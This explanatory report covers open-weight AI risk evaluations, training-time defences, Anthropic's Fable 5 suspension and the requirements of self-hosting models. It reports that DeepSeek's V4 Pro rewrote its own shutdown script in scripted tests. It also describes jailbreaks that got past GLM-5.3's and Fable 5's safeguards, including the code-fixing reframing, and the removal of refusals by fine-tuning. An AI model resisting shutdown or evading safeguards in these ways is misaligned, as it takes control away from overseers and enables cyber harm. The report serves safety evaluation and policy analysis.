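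In the best-known result, DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews. This implies that the safeguards prevented about seven in ten of the rewrites. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, notes that the tests were scripted, so neither number predicts how often this would happen in real use. The difference still matters to businesses because the downloaded model comes without the provider's safeguards. No attacker has to remove them, and a company that runs the model as an agent starts at the higher rate unless it adds safeguards of its own.

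Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found the model safer against misuse than its predecessor, but found its protections fragile, particularly in cybersecurity. Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the leading open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026). Under the policy DeepSeek published a week later, a model with these results would need only the routine assessment.

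Concordia AI ran black-box tests, in which the evaluators worked only with the model's inputs and outputs. They could observe the model without added safeguards, but they could not measure what it could do after retraining. Since the weights were already public, someone else could retrain the model and test it.

### GLM-5.2 and its successor

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested it on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks. The comparison is incomplete, however, because Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

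The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a way around this. It tested American closed models with the providers' external safeguards switched off, and ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
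| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also matches it with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts it in a similar range. In its tests on a suite of long, multi-stage attacks, however, the model often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage but solved none of the challenges.

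GLM-5.2's refusals probably depend on a stated bad purpose, which an attacker can leave out. This would explain why CAISI's findings on refusals seem at first to contradict SaferAI's. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an attack on a piece of software. For tasks like these, evaluators can test the published model without first removing its safeguards, because it already complies.

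CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and its report does not describe training the model further in hacking. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). After the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had studied GLM-5.3 separately and also found it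 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

According to Vonk's account of Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had declined to release Mythos Preview publicly in April because of this ability. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 6 percent. A reassuring result for one version of a model can therefore be out of date within a few months.

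The evaluations differ in how much of the procedure they covered.

| Model tested | Refusals trained away | Further training in a dangerous field |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes, in biology and cyberattacks |
| Inkling | Yes | None described |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | No, black-box testing | No, black-box testing |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | No | None described |

The gpt-oss test was the earliest and most thorough. GLM-5.2 is a much stronger model, so the steps its evaluators omitted matter more than they would have in 2025.

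### What attackers can add later

Published weights do not change, but the methods for getting the most out of them improve. People who kept a copy of gpt-oss can apply methods developed since August 2025, which a test at that time could not have used.

Some of those methods add tools around the model instead of changing it. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a fairly simple working environment. They noted that other researchers had raised models' hacking scores with software that tracks progress and divides an attack among several copies of a model. More attempts also help. The OpenAI team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

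Attackers can also use newer models to improve older ones. Training an open-weight model on a stronger closed model's answers, known as distillation, can pass on some of the closed model's dangerous ability, even if the attackers ask it only harmless questions in a related field. As closed models improve, attackers can make the same published weights more dangerous than the developer measured before release.

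A safety margin like DeepSeek's can allow for this, but nobody has a good way to calculate how large it should be, because the right size depends on methods that do not exist yet. Thinking Machines plans to publish a more detailed framework and says it has not settled how to treat uncertainty.

### Filtering the training data

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers try to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. The most direct method is to filter dangerous documents out of the training data. Removing the model's refusals then exposes no hidden knowledge, so an attacker has to train the model on the subject.

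In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what earlier defences added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents.

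OpenAI had no such success with gpt-oss. It reused a filter from GPT-4o and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training data. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no meaningful difference in biology. One plausible reason is that a model can still learn most of what is in a large dataset from half of it. Casper and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it, and add that developers often publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

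Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. She said the large companies could afford it but keep the details of their training secret.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even their successfully filtered models could use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who has the documents therefore doesn't need to train the model on them. The remaining protection depends on how hard the documents are to find and how well the model can apply what it has just read. Models keep getting better at applying new information.

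### Tamper-resistant training

Other researchers try to make the finished model hard to retrain, without changing its training data. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning attacks. After each one, the algorithm adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, though the model lost some general knowledge. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined defences of this type and found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the order of the training examples, could defeat them. The defences had held against the attacks their designers tried, but a real attacker can try others.

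Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this slow and expensive. That could still be worthwhile. If removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 had cost $1 million instead of about $1,200, far fewer people could do it, although this would help only until one of them published the modified model.

### Modular training

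Filtering produces a single model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer that also wants a full version, for vetted biologists or security teams, must train a second model. Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have developed a method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that needs only one training run for both versions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

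The researchers add several small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive field. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main part of the layer and the virology module both process it. The algorithm always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main part, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. When the model trains on ordinary text, the algorithm updates the main part and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the main part learns to work with or without one.

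The output of a layer is the sum

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the main part, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. To take virology out of the model, the developer sets the m for that module to 0. For an open-weight release, it would delete the module from the file.

Roland and colleagues use a "compute ratio" to measure what a model has lost. They compare the model with an ordinary one trained on all the data, and work out how far into its training the ordinary model was when it predicted text in a given field equally well. A ratio of 1 means that the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, while 0.6 means that it predicts the text only as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training.

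In a small experiment on children's stories, modular training scored 0.94 on general topics and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 on both. On one topic that both methods were meant to remove, modular training scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Scores for removed topics stay well above zero partly because a model can predict much of any text from general knowledge of the language.

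The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on general text, papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Modular training again came close to filtering. It did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data, with a ratio of 0.60 on the removed fields against 0.85 for filtering. This is useful in practice because no filter catches everything in trillions of tokens. Once the labelled virology papers had made the virology module specialise, the unlabelled ones tended to train it too.

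To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from a removed field. The modular and filtered models resisted relearning the field about equally well, while a model trained on everything and then made to "unlearn" the field recovered most of what it had lost. The attack was small, using about one-eightieth of the tokens the modular model had read in each of those fields during training and one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.

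Modular training also saves less for open-weight releases than the headline figure. Training costs a fifth as much as with filtering when a developer wants five versions with different abilities. A developer that only wants to publish one safe model needs just one filtered training run, so modular training saves it nothing. The method does help a company that publishes a restricted model and sells the full one, because the company would otherwise have to train two models.

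Such a company would have to guard the deleted modules. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of a similar method for image generators, found that reattaching the removed part restored the model's ability to produce unsafe images. In GRAM, too, switching a module back on returns the model's ability in that field to its normal level. If a virology module leaked, anyone with the published weights could reattach it.

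The method is still far from a commercial release. Roland and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the largest open-weight models. They do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also measured how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with them. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei cited the work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. He argued that mandatory pre-release testing of both open and closed models should determine how risky a model is.

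### Biology and cyberattacks

All of these methods work best when dangerous knowledge is separate from ordinary knowledge, and biology comes fairly close to this. Thinking Machines argues that much of what a model would need for a biological attack is specific experimental results, such as protocols, reagents and conditions, which it learns from particular documents and could not easily work out. Removing those documents from the training data should leave its other abilities mostly intact. The company treats this as a hypothesis, since a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct the missing information.

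Hacking depends much less on particular documents. A model needs mostly to understand code, use tools and work through long tasks, which are abilities that customers pay for. The cyber tests of gpt-oss support this, because the model failed mainly through poor general skill as an agent. Developers have worked hard to improve that skill in every model since.

Models also learn hacking by practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to improve at security work, according to Axios. Filtering training documents does not remove ability gained this way. A developer could leave such practice out of training, but an attacker could add it later. When OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss with its 264 puzzles, the model barely improved, which might suggest that the practice is hard for outsiders to supply. The same puzzles could help a stronger model more if it already manages its time and tools well, but no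 published test has settled the question.

The modular training experiments do not settle it either, although cybersecurity was one of the fields that Roland and colleagues removed. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could do badly on that and still be able to find a flaw in a browser. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

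## Restricted releases and sudden loss of access

Developers cannot yet cleanly remove hacking ability from a capable model, so those who keep their weights private have limited who may use the model and for what. These limits prevent some misuse but also leave some legitimate customers with a weaker model, stricter conditions or no access. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off every customer of its two newest models on the same day.

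### Forms of restricted access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

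On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, compared with the roughly 200 it had admitted. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders' head start would be short.

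A developer can also sell one underlying model in two versions. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look dangerous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

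Anthropic also limited the use of Fable 5 for developing other advanced language models, and at first it did not tell users when these limits applied. After a backlash, it made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

By October 2026 Anthropic had turned vetted access into a standing scheme with three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions. Individuals can apply only for the first tier, and Anthropic reviews every new applicant for the highest tier together with the US government. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it can later narrow or withdraw any access it has granted.

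OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, including Hong Kong, as Gordon notes in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). A customer can also lose access when its owner changes. *The Great Segmentation*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that OpenAI cut off the coding tool Cursor on 12 November 2026 after SpaceX bought it, citing its experience of Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts. Tunguz also reports that Z.ai's licence for its open-weight flagship, GLM-5.3, requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months to pass a security review before offering it commercially. As Tunguz describes it, the rule covers hosts, so it would not stop a business from running the model for itself.

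Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control than an ordinary API. On Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, customers bring their own data and training procedures, and the company runs the training on its servers. Thinking Machines concedes that this allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but argues that it is less risky than publishing weights because the company can monitor customers and cut off their access.

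Thinking Machines proposes to use these arrangements as steps in a staged release, beginning with API access for a small group and possibly ending with published weights. During these stages, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and might never publish some models. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify the next step, what would pause a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model that newer ones have surpassed.

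### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection. That Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report of its researchers getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

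On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg reporting in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff.

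Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut them off as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, as the company announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

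The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

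### The government's reason and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain the threat. Officials told Anthropic verbally about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

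The White House also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously.

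Anthropic argued that there was little to fix. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and repair its flaws. Fable 5 had refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. On 12 June Anthropic described the flaws found this way as few, minor and already known. On 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit.

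Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the government's response was disproportionate. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere.

Another sign of weakness came on launch day, when a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak within a few hours that drew harmful answers to single questions, and had extended it over two more days to some multi-step tasks. He called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. This was consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but it gave officials more reason to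 worry than the Amazon report alone.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the product was somewhat more restrictive when customers regained access.

The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task the technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion measures marginal risk,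 and the jailbreak that led to the suspension would have scored low on it if Anthropic's comparisons were accurate.

Customers still had no rule for predicting the next suspension. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew that if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases, his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models. Mayer Brown called it novel to use export controls on access to an AI model, and the extent of that power is part of a wider policy dispute.

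### Routes from a restriction to self-hosting

Continuity is the most direct reason to self-host. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them even if the developer loses its licence to serve foreigners or comes into conflict with the US government. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the events of June were significantly speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to obtain AI that nobody else can switch off. Ng gave no figures and named no company that had done so.

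If a model were legal only for some nationalities, its provider would have to know who was using it, down to individual employees of its customers. Forrester expects that providers would have to collect citizenship details from customers, whose legal, personnel and security departments would have to agree on who could see the data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the duty could extend to indirect use, for example when a foreign employee works with an internal tool that passes requests to a restricted model. A company that hosted a model itself would not have to give its employees' citizenship details to an AI provider, but export law might still apply.

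The Next Web (2026) reports that some developers at Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, are Canadians working from Canada. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality and keep serving Americans, Legion would have had to split its development team.

Concerns about data handling had already limited use of Fable 5 before the government stepped in. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and that Microsoft feared a rival could see customer data during an investigation. In its own office software, Microsoft made Fable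 5 a preview that a customer's administrators have to switch on, and warned that models whose providers retain data may process data outside the customer's region.

With a self-hosted model, no AI provider holds the data. Anthropic plans a less drastic remedy, a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will store the retained data in cloud systems they control. If the service works as planned, it will remove much of this reason for them to self-host.

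Refusals of legitimate security work may be the hardest problem to solve by switching to another closed model, because any developer worried about cyberattacks has reason to block the same requests. Anthropic's general models will look for flaws in a customer's own code, but its classifiers may interrupt an analyst who is taking malware apart or checking whether a flaw is exploitable. Vetted access can help, but the analyst's employer may use it only on its own code and systems unless it gets separate approval to do security work for clients. As of October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build a product, such as a code scanner, for customers to use themselves.

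A company in that position could build the scanner on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which complied with the hacking tasks that SaferAI set it. Defenders and attackers value that compliance for the same reason, so the safeguards that make closed models safer also give some security firms a reason to stop using them. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now runs an advisory firm, warned of a similar effect in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). She said a blunt restriction can "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

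Anthropic's limits on AI development work similarly. A business that wants to use a model to build its own language models has reason to prefer weights that come without a classifier to detect that use.

### What customers did and what advisers told them

The customers who reacted most publicly tried to get the closed models back. On 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the ban. They argued that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. On 23 June, Legion sued the government to overturn the order (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). A company with an equally good substitute would have had less reason to sue.

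Reactions abroad focused more on dependence on the United States. The British politician Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Two French party leaders, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, urged Europeans to back home-grown companies such as Mistral AI. Yet Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would replace one American closed model with another.

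Professional advisers mostly recommended being able to switch models. Forrester called the instinct to flee to a non-American provider "understandable and wrong", because a European or Chinese model has its own export-control and government-access risks. It advised companies to build software that can send work to several providers, test the fallback models in advance, and list every process that depends on one named model. It also told them to ask suppliers which models their products contain, since a supplier without a fallback passes its risk on to customers. Forrester suggested that companies continue to explore running models locally, both to avoid outside control and to save money.

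Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every tool that could still call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including through automatic routing, and to record when they stopped using those models and what they used instead. It warned that even a switch to Opus 4.8 might need a fresh check against customer contracts, data rules and validation procedures. The same would apply to a switch to a self-hosted model, and a company would probably have more to check.

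Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected a broader shift. He told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from Mistral, Cohere and capable Chinese open-weight developers until Washington explained its criteria. However, exploring a model takes much less commitment than moving a business process to it, and a company can also use these models through a host instead of running them itself.

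The most confident predictions came from companies with something to sell. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after the suspension and said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose more than 30 percent on the Monday, which is evidence of investors' expectations, not of customers' behavior. Traefik Labs, a software vendor, argued that open-weight models had become good enough to weaken the old case against running them locally. Higgins (2026), writing on behalf of a vendor of private models in *How Fable’s Shutdown Makes the Case for Local AI Models*, went further and claimed that such models perform "just as well" for most enterprise work. This may be true of routine tasks, but customers who were paying for Fable 5 presumably wanted it for harder ones.

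Hyperstack, which rents out the chips that many self-hosting companies would need, described the suspension as "a forced rollback mid-flight" for anyone who had built on either model (*What the Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Tells Every Non-US AI Builder*, 2026).

### Why many customers had little reason to move

Fable 5 had been out for three days, and the advisory firm Forrester found that most enterprises had tested it but not meaningfully connected it to their products. Forrester thought their teams were unlikely to be substantially affected. Organisations that had been using Mythos Preview for security work since April had more to lose.

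A good substitute was also available from the same supplier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 only four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Customers who switched to Opus 4.8 kept the same API and contract. Cursor likewise had other closed models to use when OpenAI cut it off five months later. Cursor said OpenAI had handled only about 5 percent of its traffic, and Anthropic raised its allocation of Claude the same day.

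The self-hosted alternatives were weaker. Gordon puts DeepSeek's V4, one of the leading open-weight models at the time, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. V4 was far cheaper through DeepSeek's service, at $3.48 per million output tokens against $50 for Fable 5, but price was already a reason to choose it before 12 June. The suspension was also short, so a company that started planning its own installation that weekend could easily have still been working on it when Fable 5 came back.

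Closed models would fare worse in this comparison if a government restricted several at once. Mayer Brown and DW report that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. For a few days, the newest models from both companies were therefore unavailable to most customers. Their older models were unaffected, and an administration official told Axios that the government saw no national security threat in models below the level of Mythos.

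These restrictions therefore apply mainly to the most capable models, which no open-weight model can yet replace. Self-hosting secures the level of capability just below that, which most customers could still buy as a service in June. It is much more useful to customers who could also lose access to less capable models, such as a company in Hong Kong, a company whose new owner has quarrelled with its provider, or a foreign business that thinks Washington might extend the order to older models.

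## What it takes to run a model on a company's own machines

A company that wants a model nobody else can switch off has to take over the provider's work. It has to choose a model, find enough memory to hold it, keep it running, test it, guard against misuse and eventually replace it. Whether this costs less than an API depends mostly on how busy the company can keep its processors.

### Choosing a model and checking its licence

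Many business tasks don't need the largest model. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that most agent work is easy and that companies using frontier models for it are "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, said open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on business tasks. DevRev designed the benchmark behind that claim, so another company would need to repeat the comparison on its own tasks.

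The company also has to read the licence for the exact model it plans to use, because one developer may apply different terms to different models. Tunguz reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence and two days later put its flagship GLM-5.3 under the licence that requires large hosting companies to pass a security review.

Most companies then download the weights from Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, according to Gillin. A company that self-hosts to depend less on others should keep its own copy of the weights, the licence and the software that runs them. It should also record a hash, a short code computed from the file, so it can later show that nobody has altered the weights.

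### Fitting the model in memory

The weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run them, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, at 8 or 4 bits. This halves or quarters the memory the weights need, usually with some loss of accuracy.

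| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 106 billion | 212 GB | 106 GB | 53 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 60 GB of memory, so it fits on one 80 GB processor. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, close to the largest that developers have published, needs 1.4 TB even at 4 bits. A server with eight 141 GB processors holds only 1.128 TB, so a company would need two such servers joined by a fast network. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the company still needs enough memory to hold every parameter.

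Long inputs take up memory too. For every token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token it writes. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, stores 2,048 numbers for each token in each of its 80 layers, or about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits per number. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 GB, and ten people working on different documents of that length at once would need about 330 GB.

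Published hardware estimates can leave too little working memory. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) puts an 8-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B on a single 80 GB processor. The weights take 70 GB, and the remaining 10 GB holds about 30,000 tokens, shared among everyone using the model at once. The paper also puts EXAONE 4.0, which needs 32 GB at 8 bits, on a 32 GB graphics card. That leaves no working memory, so a company would have to compress the model further or buy a second card.

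### Serving and testing it

Serving software such as the open-source vLLM loads the weights, queues requests and sends back answers. It handles many requests together because a processor spends much of its time reading weights from memory and can use each read for several users. A machine with fifty simultaneous users can therefore produce far more tokens per second in total than the same machine with one. A business that cannot tolerate an outage needs a second machine, which doubles the hardware.

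Getting the machines can take longer than installing the model. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Survey* that by April 2026 resellers needed 36 to 52 weeks to deliver servers with Nvidia's H100 processors, and that companies ordering the newer B200 in May faced a wait of 12 to 18 months. At that pace, a company that ordered H100 servers on the weekend of the Fable 5 suspension would receive them in February 2027 at the earliest, more than seven months after Anthropic restored the model. Renting servers is much quicker, but it leaves the company dependent on the provider.

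Before deploying the model, the company has to test the compressed version on its own tasks, with the prompts and tools it will use. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, says that the software around a model, often called a harness, probably affects results more than the choice among current frontier models. Box now tests models and harnesses together. A company that tries an open-weight model inside software written for Claude may blame the model for problems caused by a poor fit between the two.

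### Safeguards and duties that pass to the company

Providers of closed models watch for misuse across all their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes fraud, sophisticated cyberattacks, and stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers. Anthropic argues that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A company that hosts its own model has to do that monitoring itself, or an intruder with an employee's password could use the model for weeks unnoticed.

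The company needs a separate account for each user, usage logs, and alerts for unusual activity. It may also want a filter that checks requests and answers, and it should restrict what an agent can do with its tools. These limits on agents are necessary even when every user is honest, as the shutdown tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed. A company that keeps the shutdown control on a separate system the agent can't access doesn't have to rely on the model's good behaviour.

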